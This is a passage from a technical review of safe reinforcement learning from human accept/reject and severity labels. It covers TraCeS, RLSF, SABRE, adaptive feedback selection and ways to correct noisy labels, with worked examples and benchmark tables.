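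$$f_t=\frac{\hat p_t}{\hat p_{t-1}},\qquad \hat p(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} f_t .$$

All the intermediate predictions cancel, so the second equation always holds. A factor near 1 means the step adds almost no evidence of a violation. A factor well below 1 means the predicted chance that the trajectory is still acceptable drops suddenly at that step. Steps after a violation can have factors near 1 again, because the probability has already fallen and they don't reduce it further.

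A small gated recurrent unit updates the estimator's summary of the trajectory after each state and action. A second network compares the summaries from before and after the step and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve. The estimator draws a random number from that curve, exponentiates it to get a positive number $U_t$, and sets $\log f_t=-U_t$, which keeps every factor between 0 and 1. The spread indicates how uncertain the estimator is, and *TraCeS* uses it to choose which trajectories to have labelled.

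For training, the estimator adds up the log-factors to get $\hat p$ and compares it with the label $\psi$, which is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". The loss is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for two-valued labels:

$$-\big[\psi\log\hat p+(1-\psi)\log(1-\hat p)\big].$$

This is the same kind of product that Chirra and colleagues couldn't fit over long segments. *TraCeS* makes it easier to fit by summing logarithms and keeping each log-factor at or above −7. In most of the experiments, it also trains on labels for the early parts of a trajectory, where the product has fewer factors.

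The loss doesn't pick out the harmful step within a single trajectory. Its derivative with respect to $\log f_t$ is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$ for every step of a rejected trajectory and −1 for every step of an accepted one, so each label moves all the log factors in its trajectory equally, down for a rejection and up for an acceptance. The network learns to tell steps apart because it has to fit many trajectories. Acceptances often raise the factor for picking up the box back towards 1, but rarely raise the factor for pushing the box over the rug. If a harmless action always accompanied a harmful one, the labels couldn't show which of the two caused the rejections.

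### From factors to costs

Constrained planners add costs, while *TraCeS* multiplies factors, but taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The cost of a step is $c_t=-\log f_t$, using natural logarithms, and the total cost of a trajectory is $-\log\hat p(\tau)$. If the required acceptance rate is $d$, the budget for the average total cost is $-\log d$, which is about 0.105 when $d=0.9$.

A trajectory of four steps shows how this works:

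| Step | Factor | Probability of no violation so far | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.916 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.030 |

The total cost is 0.977, more than nine times the budget, and 94% of it comes from the third step. If the agent replaced that step with one whose factor was 0.99, the total would fall to 0.071, within the budget. The policy then learns from these costs using the Lagrangian method. As in the 2024 work, the policy also receives the recurrent summary, because the cost of a step can depend on what happened before it.

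### Why the budget is conservative

The user's requirement is that the average predicted acceptance, $\mathbb{E}[\hat p]$, is at least $d$. The planner instead limits the average of $-\log\hat p$, which is a stricter condition. The reason is Jensen's inequality, which follows from the shape of the logarithm. The curve $\log x$ lies on or below each of its tangents. Taking the tangent at the mean score $m=\mathbb{E}[\hat p]$ gives, for every trajectory,

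$$\log\hat p(\tau)\le\log m+\frac{\hat p(\tau)-m}{m}.$$

Averaged over the policy's trajectories, the last term is zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\log\hat p]\le\log\mathbb{E}[\hat p].$$

If the left side is at least $\log d$, so is the right side. Any policy within the budget therefore meets the requirement, but some policies that meet the requirement exceed the budget.

Suppose 95% of a policy's trajectories score 0.999 and 5% score 0.01. The mean score is about 0.95, comfortably above 0.9. The average cost, however, is

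$$0.95\times0.001+0.05\times4.605\approx0.231,$$

more than twice the budget of 0.105, so the planner rejects the policy. To fit within the budget, no more than about 2.3% of the trajectories could score 0.01. If the bad trajectories scored 0.0001 instead, the limit would be about 1.1%. The more certain the estimator is about violations, the fewer of them it allows, and a setting of $d=0.9$ can end up requiring acceptance rates close to 99%.

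Low and colleagues prove that the gap between the two sides of Jensen's inequality is at most $\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)/(2\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the lowest possible score. In the example above, $\epsilon=0.01$ gives a bound of about 232, while the actual gap is 0.18. They describe the bound as a worst-case diagnostic, and it is too loose to help a user choose $d$. They expect the gap to shrink as the estimator stabilizes during training. But the variance also depends on the policy. A perfect estimator's scores would still have a variance of 0.09 if the policy were acceptable in exactly 90% of runs.

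The extra strictness seems useful. When Low and Kumar trained agents on the original requirement instead of the bound, the agents missed the 90% target on every robot-control task. One likely reason is a weak gradient, like the one that overconfident severity models produce. Changing a log-factor alters the original requirement only in proportion to $\hat p$, so the worst trajectories give the policy almost no guidance. With logarithmic costs, the effect doesn't shrink as the score falls. In four tests of *TraCeS*, setting $d$ to 0.99, 0.9 or 0.8 made little difference, but at 0.5 the average cost exceeded the hidden limit every time.

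This safety margin applies only to predicted acceptance, so it doesn't protect against harm the estimator misses. For tasks without a fixed end, Low and colleagues use discounting, which also loosens the budget, just as it loosens the tolerances in the linear program.

### Results with a hidden limit

The main experiments use eight simulated tasks. In four, a small robot or car circles an area for 500 steps and should stay inside its boundaries. In the other four, simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker run as fast as they can for 1,000 steps under a speed limit. The simulator adds 1 to a hidden cost at each unsafe step and rejects a trajectory once the total passes 25. *TraCeS* uses only the labels. RLSF also uses the limit of 25, and the Lagrangian method in the second column uses the limit and the costs. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average hidden cost, over eight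 training runs.

| Task | Lagrangian, costs known | RLSF, limit known | *TraCeS* | Trajectories labelled for *TraCeS* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point robot, circle 1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 | 5,830 |
| Point robot, circle 2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 39.9 / 2.6 | 41.1 / 19.8 | 5,465 |
| Car, circle 1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 | 4,005 |
| Car, circle 2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 4,341 |
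| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 | 4,657 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 | 2,749 |
| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,611 / 17.1 | 2,993 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 | 5,735 |

*TraCeS* kept the average cost below 25 on all eight tasks, and on four further tasks where robots run along an avenue. Its reward was 1% to 21% lower than that of the method given the costs on seven tasks, and higher on Hopper. A simpler baseline, which learned a cost for each step and a limit at the same time, went over 25 on five of the eight tasks despite using at least as many labelled trajectories. Its problem is that the labels can't determine the total cost or the limit, because adding the same amount to both leaves every prediction unchanged. *TraCeS* avoids this by predicting acceptance directly.

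The comparison with RLSF is closer. *TraCeS* earned more reward on six tasks, but RLSF did better on both reward and cost for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. RLSF used more labelled trajectories on these tasks, about 15,200 on Walker2d against 5,700 for *TraCeS*. Low and colleagues appear to have given RLSF labels based on whether the total cost had passed 25, whereas RLSF was designed for labels that mark any segment containing an unsafe step. The results may therefore understate how well RLSF can perform.

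The planner was supposed to achieve a 90% acceptance rate, which an average cost below 25 doesn't guarantee. If half the trajectories have a cost of 20 and half have a cost of 28, the average is 24 but the oracle rejects half of them. The average of 24.1 on Walker2d could therefore include many rejected trajectories. The 2024 experiments tested the requirement better by measuring the share of safe trajectories directly.

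The number of labelled trajectories also understates the amount of labelling. The oracle gave a label every 20 steps, so each 1,000-step trajectory had 50 labels, and the 4,657 trajectories for Ant had more than 230,000. A person would have less to do, because an unacceptable trajectory stays unacceptable, so they would need only to name the first bad checkpoint. The counts also leave out the labelled trajectories used to train the estimator before the policy started learning. Without this pretraining, *TraCeS* still kept the cost below 25 on all four tasks tested, but it earned less reward.

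### Whether the costs fall on the right steps

A policy could stay within the limit even if the estimator assigned cost to the wrong steps. Low and colleagues therefore compared the learned costs with the hidden ones for Ant, Walker2d and two of the avenue tasks. The estimator's scores were high for trajectories with a total hidden cost below 25 and dropped quickly above it, with the most scatter near the limit. Steps with no hidden cost had below-average learned costs. The learned cost was above average in short windows around the step where the hidden total passed 25.

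Frequent labels made it easier to work out which steps caused a bad label. In the avenue tasks, the oracle labelled every fifth step and the windows were also five steps long, so the labels alone were almost enough to locate the violation. The Ant and Walker2d results are more convincing because their labels were 20 steps apart. Low and colleagues do not report this check for estimators trained on a single label at the end.

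Even an accurate peak can mislead, because the step that takes the total past 25 is no worse than the unsafe steps before it. Suppose the oracle rejects a trajectory when the robot has dirtied more than five of the rug's 20 cells. It is then reasonable for the estimator to put nearly all the cost on the sixth cell. These costs are still useful for planning, since the rule accepts a route that dirties five cells. But someone who read them as an explanation might conclude that the first five cells did no harm. Low and colleagues acknowledge that the learned costs are useful for control but don't recover the hidden ones.

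A method can blame a bad label on the step where the harm occurs or on an earlier step that made it likely. If a car speeds up towards a puddle beside a pedestrian, the violation happens at the splash, but the mistake was to accelerate. *TraCeS* defines its factors by whether a violation has already happened, so most of the cost should fall on the splash. The planner then has to learn that accelerating leads to high costs later.

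*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., 2026) instead measures how each step changes the prediction for the whole trajectory. The method learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, in which a supervisor stopped each unsafe one at its first violation. After each step, a recurrent network predicts from the trajectory so far whether it will end in a violation, and the step's cost is the change in that prediction. A correction at the last step makes the costs add up to the trajectory's label. For example, if the predictions are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and the trajectory turns out to be safe (label 0), the costs are 0.1, 0.5 and −0.6. The last cost is the change of −0.3 plus a correction of −0.3.

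Since the totals match the labels, limiting the learned costs is equivalent to limiting the original ones, even if the network predicts badly. But matching totals don't show that the costs fall on the right steps. In a highway simulation, the learned cost rose gradually as the car approached other traffic, while a method that used only the final label concentrated the cost at the point of violation. Across highway driving and a robot-arm task, violations fell roughly fivefold. Gelo and colleagues caution that the method finds statistical associations, so it identifies risky situations rather than the actions that caused the harm. The same caution applies to RLSF and *TraCeS*, which also learn from whatever occurs together in the labelled trajectories.

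### Fewer labels on each trajectory

To test how much the labels along the way matter, Low and colleagues increased the gap between them from 20 steps to 40 and 100. Each run had 1,000 labelled trajectories. Each cell again gives the average reward, then the average hidden cost.

| Task | Every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 2,522 / 16.3 | 2,767 / 14.3 | 2,803 / 14.0 |
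| HalfCheetah | 2,086 / 21.3 | 2,131 / 28.3 | 1,991 / 22.6 |
| Hopper | 1,426 / 18.0 | 1,505 / 24.5 | 1,502 / 26.3 |
| Walker2d | 1,657 / 22.6 | 1,398 / 29.6 | 1,380 / 28.0 |

With labels every 20 steps, all four tasks stayed below the limit of 25. At each of the longer intervals, two of the four exceeded it. Walker2d declined most, losing reward as well as exceeding the limit. Low and colleagues suggest that a fast walker moves close to the speed limit, so small errors in the learned costs change its behaviour a lot. Ant improved with fewer labels, which is harder to explain. Results varied so much between training runs that those for any single task are weak evidence.

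The hardest test gave each of 5,000 trajectories a single label at the end. The average cost was 16.6 for Ant and 6.2 for a car on the avenue, both well within the limit. An ant-like robot on the avenue slightly exceeded the limit at 26.6, and HalfCheetah reached 50.8, with large differences between runs. One label per trajectory can therefore be enough, but not reliably. For the 1,000-step tasks, this test used a tenth as many labels as labelling 1,000 trajectories every 20 steps, but the oracle had to watch five times as many trajectories.

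### Harm that can be undone

*TraCeS* assumes that once part of a trajectory is unacceptable, no later action can make the trajectory acceptable again. Because every factor is at most 1, the predicted probability of no violation can only stay the same or fall. The benchmarks can't test this assumption because their hidden costs never go down and the limit is fixed.

The rug rule of Srivastava and colleagues fits the assumption. The dirty share of the rug can't fall while the robot pushes the box, so once it passes 25% the harm stays severe. The rule wouldn't fit if the robot could clean the rug and the oracle judged only the final state of the room.

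The estimator can't fit the rule for splashing an empty pavement, because the share of the route spent splashing falls as clear steps are added. In the earlier example of two splashes in four steps followed by 16 clear steps, an oracle that labelled the drive at both points would reject it at step 4 and accept it at step 20. The estimator can't match both labels, because $\hat p_{20}$ can't be higher than $\hat p_4$. Its best prediction for this drive alone is 0.5 at both points.

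Labelling only completed routes might avoid the contradiction but could make the credit assignment wrong. The estimator could keep every factor near 1 during the drive and put the whole cost on the final step, when its summary contains the final share of splashes. Its predictions would be correct, but it would attribute the cost to reaching the goal. A finite state controller avoids this problem because it doesn't assign costs to steps.

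The forecasting method of Gelo and colleagues gives a negative cost to any step that lowers the predicted risk. In the driving example, clear steps could cancel out some of the cost of earlier splashes. However, their supervisor stops each trajectory at the first violation, so their data would never include a drive that recovers from one.

A user could also replace the rule with one whose violations are irreversible, meaning that clear driving afterwards can't undo them. Examples are a limit on the total number of splashes and a limit on the share of splashes in any 20 consecutive steps, like the moving windows that Low and Kumar used. Neither is equivalent to the original rule. A fixed total penalises long journeys, and a window penalises a short burst of splashing that the original rule would allow.

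### From accept/reject labels to severity

*TraCeS* learns only from accept/reject labels, so if the oracle rejects any harm, mild and severe harm get the same label, as they do under strict approval. Low and colleagues leave ordered severity levels to future work, as do Gelo and colleagues.

The method could be extended by training two estimators on the same severity labels, one that counts both mild and severe harm as violations and one that counts only severe harm. Each would have its own budget, so a user could require 90% of trajectories to be free of any harm and 99% to be free of severe harm, with budgets of about 0.105 and 0.010. On the rug, the first estimator would put its cost on the first dirty cell, and the second would put its cost on the sixth. Both kinds of violation would have to be irreversible, and the second estimator would need enough severe examples to learn from. Unless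 the training ruled it out, the estimates could also be inconsistent. For example, a trajectory could be given a 20% chance of severe harm but only a 10% chance of any harm.

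## Choosing which behaviour to have labelled

Suppose severe harm occurs in 1% of an agent's trajectories and a person labels 75 of them at random, as many as Srivastava and colleagues used to train their box-pushing controller. The chance that none of the 75 is severe is

$$0.99^{75}\approx 0.47.$$

So nearly half the time, the severity model would have no example of the harm that is most important to predict. You would need 299 labels for a 95% chance of at least one severe case, and 1,000 for an average of ten.

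Running the task usually costs much less than having a person judge the result, so the agent can produce thousands of trajectories and choose which ones to show. If a selection rule raised the share of severe cases among the labelled trajectories from 1% to 5%, the chance that 75 labels would include no severe case would fall to about 2%. But the trajectories have to be selected before anyone has judged them, so the published methods rely on substitutes for severity, such as how unfamiliar a trajectory is or how uncertain the model's prediction for it is.

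### Novel trajectories

RLSF learns a cost for each step from labels on longer segments. After each round of data collection, the oracle labels all the novel trajectories and no others. Chirra and colleagues call a state novel if it has never appeared in a labelled trajectory, and a trajectory novel if it contains at least $e$ novel states.

In a continuous environment, almost no state occurs twice exactly, so RLSF groups similar states using a technique called SimHash. It multiplies the list of numbers that describes a state, $s$, by a fixed random matrix $M$ and keeps only the signs of the results:

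$$\phi(s)=\operatorname{sign}(Ms).$$

States with the same pattern of signs count as the same state. Doubling every number in $s$ leaves the signs unchanged, so if a state consisted only of a robot's velocity, moving slowly and moving fast in the same direction would give the same pattern. Giving $M$ more rows makes the groups smaller, so more trajectories count as novel. The published pseudocode reverses the novelty test, but the text describes it correctly.

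Chirra and colleagues chose novelty because a neural network's estimates of its uncertainty are often unreliable, and training several networks to see where they disagree takes a lot of computation. A model is also likely to make mistakes in states it has never trained on, and the policy keeps reaching new ones as it improves. Queries become less frequent as fewer states are new, and they stop when no trajectory is novel. In a comparison over three training runs, this approach used about 1,950 queries and beat both random selection and selection by the model's uncertainty, which each had 2,000.

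One drawback is that the user can't easily set the number of labels in advance. When Low and colleagues ran RLSF on eight tasks, it used between about 3,200 and 15,200 labelled trajectories.

A bigger problem is the assumption that familiar states need no more labels, which fails when harm depends on history. Suppose a robot has dirtied each of a rug's 20 cells at some point, but never more than a few in one run. If it now dirties ten in one run, the harm is severe under the 25% rule, but every state may be familiar, in which case RLSF doesn't request a label. A new action in a familiar state also goes unlabelled unless it leads to an unfamiliar state. Chirra and colleagues tried counting state-action pairs instead, but performance got worse.

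### Trajectories with variable cost estimates

*TraCeS* ranks trajectories by how much its estimate of their total cost varies, since the estimator draws each step's cost, $c_t$, at random. The score is the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of the total cost divided by its mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}(\tau)=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \operatorname{Var}[c_t]}}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[c_t]}.$$

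The variances add because the draws for different steps are independent once the trajectory is fixed. The agent collects a batch of trajectories, sends those with the highest scores to the oracle, and retrains the estimator on the old and new labels.

The score is higher for trajectories whose predicted cost falls on a few steps. Suppose two trajectories each have an expected total cost of 1. In the first, each of 100 steps has a mean cost of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The variations largely cancel out, so the CV of the total is 0.1. In the second, a single step has a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so the CV is 1 and the oracle sees this trajectory first.

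Dividing by the mean can also give a high score to a trajectory whose label the estimator is nearly sure of. A trajectory with a mean total cost of 0.001 and a standard deviation of 0.001 also scores 1, although the estimator gives it about a 99.9% chance of being acceptable. Low and colleagues caution that the score measures spread and not how much the estimator lacks data.

Each run of the method used 1,000 trajectories, labelled at regular checkpoints. The average hidden cost stayed below the limit of 25 on all twelve tasks, whereas the simpler baseline that learns a cost and a limit together exceeded it on ten. Using fewer labelled trajectories reduced the reward on some tasks. The reward on Walker2d was a quarter lower than with about 5,700 labelled trajectories, while the reward for a car on the avenue barely fell. Individual runs could still exceed the limit. On the second circle task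 for the point robot, the average cost was 22.1 with a standard deviation of 17.7 over eight runs, so at least one run must have exceeded 25.

Low and colleagues then repeated the experiment with trajectories chosen at random. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average hidden cost. The last four tasks take place on the avenue.

| Task | Random selection | Selection by CV |
| --- | --- | --- |
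| Point robot, circle 1 | 40.1 / 17.0 | 41.4 / 23.6 |
| Point robot, circle 2 | 40.8 / 17.0 | 39.5 / 22.1 |
| Car, circle 1 | 15.3 / 15.3 | 15.8 / 13.3 |
| Car, circle 2 | 14.3 / 14.8 | 15.1 / 22.6 |
| Ant | 2,498 / 20.1 | 2,522 / 16.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,152 / 22.4 | 2,086 / 21.3 |
| Hopper | 1,293 / 31.1 | 1,426 / 18.0 |
| Walker2d | 1,361 / 18.9 | 1,657 / 22.6 |
| AntRun | 459 / 24.6 | 494 / 23.0 |
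| BallRun | 402 / 30.8 | 414 / 24.3 |
| CarRun | 559 / 20.0 | 566 / 21.4 |
| DroneRun | 411 / 10.2 | 423 / 7.8 |

Random selection exceeded the cost limit on Hopper and BallRun. Its costs on Hopper varied widely between runs, so chance may explain part of the gap there. The gap on BallRun is smaller but more consistent. On five other tasks, random selection had a lower cost than selection by CV, but usually less reward.

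Low and colleagues think that choosing which behaviour to label matters on these two tasks because early runs can contain large, concentrated violations. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about rare harm, since a random sample of such runs would contain many violations anyway.

### Actions on which the remaining rules disagree

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) proposes SABRE, a method that starts with a set of candidate safety rules and discards any that contradict a label. It collects labels only for actions on which the remaining rules disagree.

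Suppose that driving fast past a pedestrian is unsafe within some unknown distance. The oracle has approved it at 10 metres and disapproved of it at 2 metres, so the limit could be anywhere between the two. Every limit in that range makes 12 metres safe and 1 metre unsafe, so labels for those distances would add no information. Whether 6 metres is safe depends on the limit, so SABRE requests a label for that distance.

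The car doesn't have to drive fast at 6 metres to find out. The oracle answers between runs and can judge any action in a state the agent has visited, including actions it didn't take. The car can pass slowly and ask afterwards whether passing fast would have been safe. The full procedure is:

1. Find the policies that every remaining rule considers safe.
2. Among these, train one that visits as many disputed states as possible.
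3. Run it for a batch of episodes, ask about every disputed action in the states it visited, and discard the rules that the answers contradict.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then return to step 1, where more policies may now count as safe.
5. After $H$ such rounds, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, train a policy for the task itself, using only policies that every remaining rule considers safe.

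If the true rule is one of the candidates, correct labels never eliminate it. Any action that all the remaining rules accept is therefore safe, so the agent is certain to take no unsafe action during training. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the final policy's reward is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best that a safe policy can earn. RLSF and *TraCeS* do not guarantee safety during training, and Low and colleagues acknowledge that early exploration can be unsafe.

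SABRE's guarantees rest on several assumptions:

- The true rule is among the candidates, and the candidates are not too flexible. A quantity called the VC dimension, $d_{\mathrm{VC}}$, measures their flexibility.
- The agent starts with one policy that is known to be safe, such as a robot vacuum cleaner standing still.
- It has a learning algorithm that can come close to maximising any reward while using only permitted policies.
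- A limited number of policies, $d_\Pi$, can cover all the states that safe policies reach.
- The disputed region shrinks quickly enough as the remaining rules get closer to the true one. A coefficient $d_\theta$ measures this, and smaller values are better.

Under these assumptions, with high probability, the number of labels is at most of order

$$|A|\,H^2\,\log(1/\varepsilon)\,\log(1/\delta)\,d_\Pi\,d_\theta^2\,d_{\mathrm{VC}},$$

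ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The corresponding bound on the number of episodes grows at least as fast as $H^4/\varepsilon$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore triples the bound on labels but multiplies the bound on episodes by at least 100. The difference arises because each batch roughly halves the chance of meeting a disputed state. The agent needs more and more episodes to find disputed states, but it asks about nothing else along the way. Ten halvings reduce the chance about a thousandfold.

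The bound is less useful in a small environment, where $d_\Pi$ can be as large as the number of states. The bound then exceeds the number of labels needed to judge every action in every state once. It is more useful when an agent sees a huge variety of inputs, such as camera images, that come from a few underlying situations.

Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a five-step task with four actions and 21 underlying states. Over 7,000 episodes, it took no unsafe actions, reached a nearly optimal reward and requested labels for roughly 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered. A standard learning algorithm that did not account for safety reached a similar reward but took many unsafe actions. SABRE's reward was lower early on because it first explored a low-reward route where it could learn the safety rule faster.

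When SABRE is applied to side effects, its weakest assumption is that the candidate rules include the true one. Suppose every candidate uses only speed and distance, but driving fast is also unsafe on ice. The remaining rules could all classify a fast pass on an icy road as safe, and SABRE would then allow it without requesting a label. Bennett and colleagues call this a major limitation, and it applies directly to harm that the designer didn't foresee. Adding many more candidate rules makes the omission less likely, but the rules then disagree more often, so the agent requests more labels and has fewer permitted actions.

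### Choosing the form of feedback as well

A person may be willing to approve or reject an action but unwilling to guide a robot's arm by hand. Anand and Saisubramanian's adaptive querying method therefore chooses both the states to ask about and the form of the question.

The method first groups states with similar features into clusters. In each round it requests a label for at least one state from every cluster, and it assigns more of the remaining requests to clusters where the latest feedback contradicted the model's earlier predictions. This can help when a harm is rare. In a simulated navigation task, driving on grass is mild harm and driving through a puddle on grass is severe. The relevant features have only three possible combinations, so with three clusters, puddles on grass can form their own cluster. Every round would then include a puddle on grass, even if only one location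 in a thousand had one.

The method measures contradictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they differ. For each state, it compares the shares of actions that are harmless, mild and severe. If the model predicted that all four actions were harmless and the person marks one as severe, the shares change from (1, 0, 0) to (0.75, 0, 0.25). The divergence is then infinite because the predicted share of severe actions was zero, so an implementation needs a small correction. The comparison also ignores which action has which label, so a model that predicts severe harm from turning left, when turning right causes it, gets a divergence of zero.

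To choose the form of feedback, the method gives each form $f$ the score

$$\frac{P_f}{D_f\,C_f}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f}},$$

where $P_f$ is the chance that the person will answer, $C_f$ is the effort it takes, $t$ is the number of the current round, and $n_f$ is how often the person has already given this form. $D_f$ is the divergence that remained between the labels and the model's predictions the last time the model trained on this form. It is in the denominator because, as Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Feedback Selection for Learning to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain, a lower value means that the feedback helped the model more. However, $D_f$ can also be low because the answers only repeated what the model already predicted.

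Suppose approval has a 90% chance of an answer, an effort of 1 and a remaining divergence of 0.5, while corrections have a 50% chance, an effort of 3 and a divergence of 0.1. The first term is then 1.8 for approval and 1.67 for corrections. In round 10, after eight approvals and one correction, the second term adds 0.54 for approval and 1.52 for corrections, so the robot asks for a correction, mainly because it has rarely tried one.

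The robot has to know in advance how likely the person is to answer in each form and how much effort each form takes. It stops asking when the budget runs out or when the divergence between labels and predictions falls below a threshold. The divergence doesn't account for which action each label belongs to, so the robot could stop while its model still predicts side effects for the wrong actions.

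#### Tests in simulation and on a robot arm

The latest version of the study, published in February 2026, tests the method on three simulated tasks and with people. In simulation, the method caused about as much harm as the alternatives or less. The alternatives included always choosing the least demanding form of feedback, always choosing the form most likely to get an answer, and picking states at random. Using the stopping rule to end the queries early gave similar results.

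In an earlier version, Anand and Saisubramanian report that avoiding harm raised the average task cost from 36 to 49 in navigation and from 36 to 63 in a task where the robot has to get past vases. Much of this increase was hard to avoid, because an agent that knew all the true penalties had costs of 51 and 54 respectively.

In the main human study, 30 people trained a physical robot arm to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box across a table with obstacles on it. Hitting something fragile counted as severe with the box but mild with the toy, and hitting something sturdy with the box was also mild. The researchers set this rule, so the study tested how well people could teach a given standard, not what they considered harmful. Every participant tried four ways of choosing questions. The workload ratings run from 1 to 7, with lower meaning less work.

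| Method | Average penalty | Workload |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive states and forms | 3.83 | 2.34 |
| Adaptive forms, random states | 11.55 | 2.26 |
| Adaptive states, demonstrations only | 10.50 | 2.56 |
| Earlier method that infers how rationally the person answers | 5.00 | 2.64 |

Choosing both the states and the forms clearly led to less harm than choosing only one. The advantage over the earlier method is much less certain, because the difference of 1.17 is smaller than the standard error of the adaptive result, 1.21. The only significant difference in workload between the four methods was that choosing states at random took less work than the earlier method, although Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that adaptive querying reduces workload.

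Participants also rated demonstrations, which in this study meant moving a robot arm by hand, as significantly more work than approvals. Saisubramanian and colleagues had expected demonstrations to be relatively easy to give. Participants gave the adaptive method an average of 3.14 out of 7, below the midpoint, for how well the robot's questions matched the states they considered important.

### Harm the model is confidently wrong about

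Selection by uncertainty works best when the model is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong. A model trained on 75 trajectories, none of them severe, may give a severe trajectory a 99% chance of being harmless because it resembles the harmless ones. An uncertainty ranking then puts that trajectory behind hundreds of borderline cases of mild harm, so the oracle never labels it and the model's error goes uncorrected.

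The CV score has this weakness because the same network predicts both the costs and their spread, and nothing in its training ensures a large spread for unfamiliar harm. Novelty sampling doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can catch such a mistake if the harm involves new states. Adaptive querying responds to any wrong prediction, however confident, but only after one of its queries has included the harmful action.

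A simple precaution is to choose some of the trajectories for labelling at random. If 200 of 1,000 labels go to random trajectories, the chance of including at least one case of a harm that occurs in 1% of trajectories is about 87%. For a harm that occurs in 0.1%, the chance is only 18%. Including random trajectories may not reduce performance much, since *TraCeS* stayed below the limit on ten of twelve tasks with random selection alone, but Low and colleagues did not test a mixture.

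Random labels become more useful after the agent has replanned, because the new plan may exploit the model's errors. A harm that occurred in 1% of the old trajectories can then occur in nearly all the new ones. A few random labels would reveal it, while an uncertainty ranking could still miss it. This check is best done in simulation, because the agent has to cause the harm before anyone can label it.

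## Wrong, biased and conflicting labels

Suppose an agent's log contains two drives through puddles with identical features, one labelled "none" and the other "severe". The labeller may have pressed the wrong key, or two people with different standards may have judged one drive each. Both labels may also be right, because a pedestrian stood beside the second puddle and the log has no feature for pedestrians.

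Collecting more labels helps only when people sometimes press the wrong key, because random mistakes average out. It doesn't change anyone's standard or supply a missing feature. Showing people the same recordings again can help tell these causes apart. If one person gives the same recording two different labels, the cause is probably a random mistake. If each person is consistent but they disagree with each other, their standards probably differ. If everyone agrees on each recording but recordings with the same features get different labels, the features are missing something that people can see.

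### Random mistakes when severe harm is rare

Suppose 20 of 1,000 trajectories are severe and the oracle gets 5% of its labels wrong at random. On average, it labels 19 of the 20 severe trajectories as severe, along with 49 of the other 980. Only 19 of these 68 "severe" labels, or 28%, are correct, even though 95% of all the labels are.

False alarms make the "severe" labels less reliable far more than missed cases do. If the oracle never missed a severe trajectory but raised as many false alarms, only 29% of its "severe" labels would be right. If it missed as many as before but raised false alarms on only 0.5% of the other trajectories, about 80% would be right. One remedy, which takes only 68 more judgements, is to have someone judge the flagged trajectories again and keep only those marked "severe" twice. This leaves about 18 real cases and two or three false alarms, so about 88% of the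 remaining labels are right. This assumes that mistakes in the two judgements are independent, which is doubtful for trajectories that are hard to judge.

The effect of wrong labels on a planner with zero tolerance depends on the severity model. If the model has few features and many labels for each combination of them, it learns the error rate along with the rule. A finite state controller, for example, would output "severe" with a probability of about 5% after a harmless drive. The model then predicts some severe harm for every route, so the linear program has no solution.

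A flexible model trained on few labels may memorise individual mistakes. It then rules out some harmless routes, which slows the agent down, and marks some severe routes as harmless, which is worse. If the oracle mislabels each severe trajectory independently with probability 5%, the chance of at least one such error in 20 severe trajectories is $1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$. If severe routes are quicker than harmless ones, the planner will choose the mislabelled route every time.

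### Correcting for a known error rate

Let $\mu$ be the share of severe trajectories that the oracle misses and $\nu$ the share of other trajectories that it wrongly marks as severe. If $p$ is the true share of severe trajectories, the share of "severe" labels is

$$q=\nu+(1-\mu-\nu)\,p,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{q-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}.$$

In the example, $q=0.068$ and both error rates are 0.05, which gives $p=0.018/0.9=0.02$, the true share. The same formula can adjust a planner's tolerance. A user who wants no severe harm should cap the predicted rate of "severe" labels at 0.05 instead of 0, because even a harmless policy would receive "severe" labels at that rate by mistake.

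Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, apply this correction to the training of reward models, which score the answers of language models. They also correct the loss for each label. With both error rates at 5%, a "severe" label contributes

$$1.056\,\ell(\text{severe})-0.056\,\ell(\text{not severe}),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary loss for each answer, and a "not severe" label contributes the reverse. Averaged over the oracle's mistakes, this equals the loss on correct labels. The correction requires $\mu+\nu<1$, and it amplifies chance variation as the sum approaches 1. With both rates at 40%, the weights become 3 and −2, so a few unlucky labels can swing the model a long way.

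Correcting the labels requires knowing the error rates, which generally can't be worked out from the noisy labels alone. The 68 "severe" labels could come from 20 severe trajectories and a 5% error rate, or from 68 severe trajectories and no errors. Pan and colleagues therefore use a small set of clean labels, which could come from experts or repeated judgements. They train a network to estimate both error rates separately for each item, since people make more mistakes on hard cases. Training adjusts these estimates until the corrected labels, paired with their items, match the clean set as closely as possible. In their experiments, this worked better than earlier ways of handling noisy labels.

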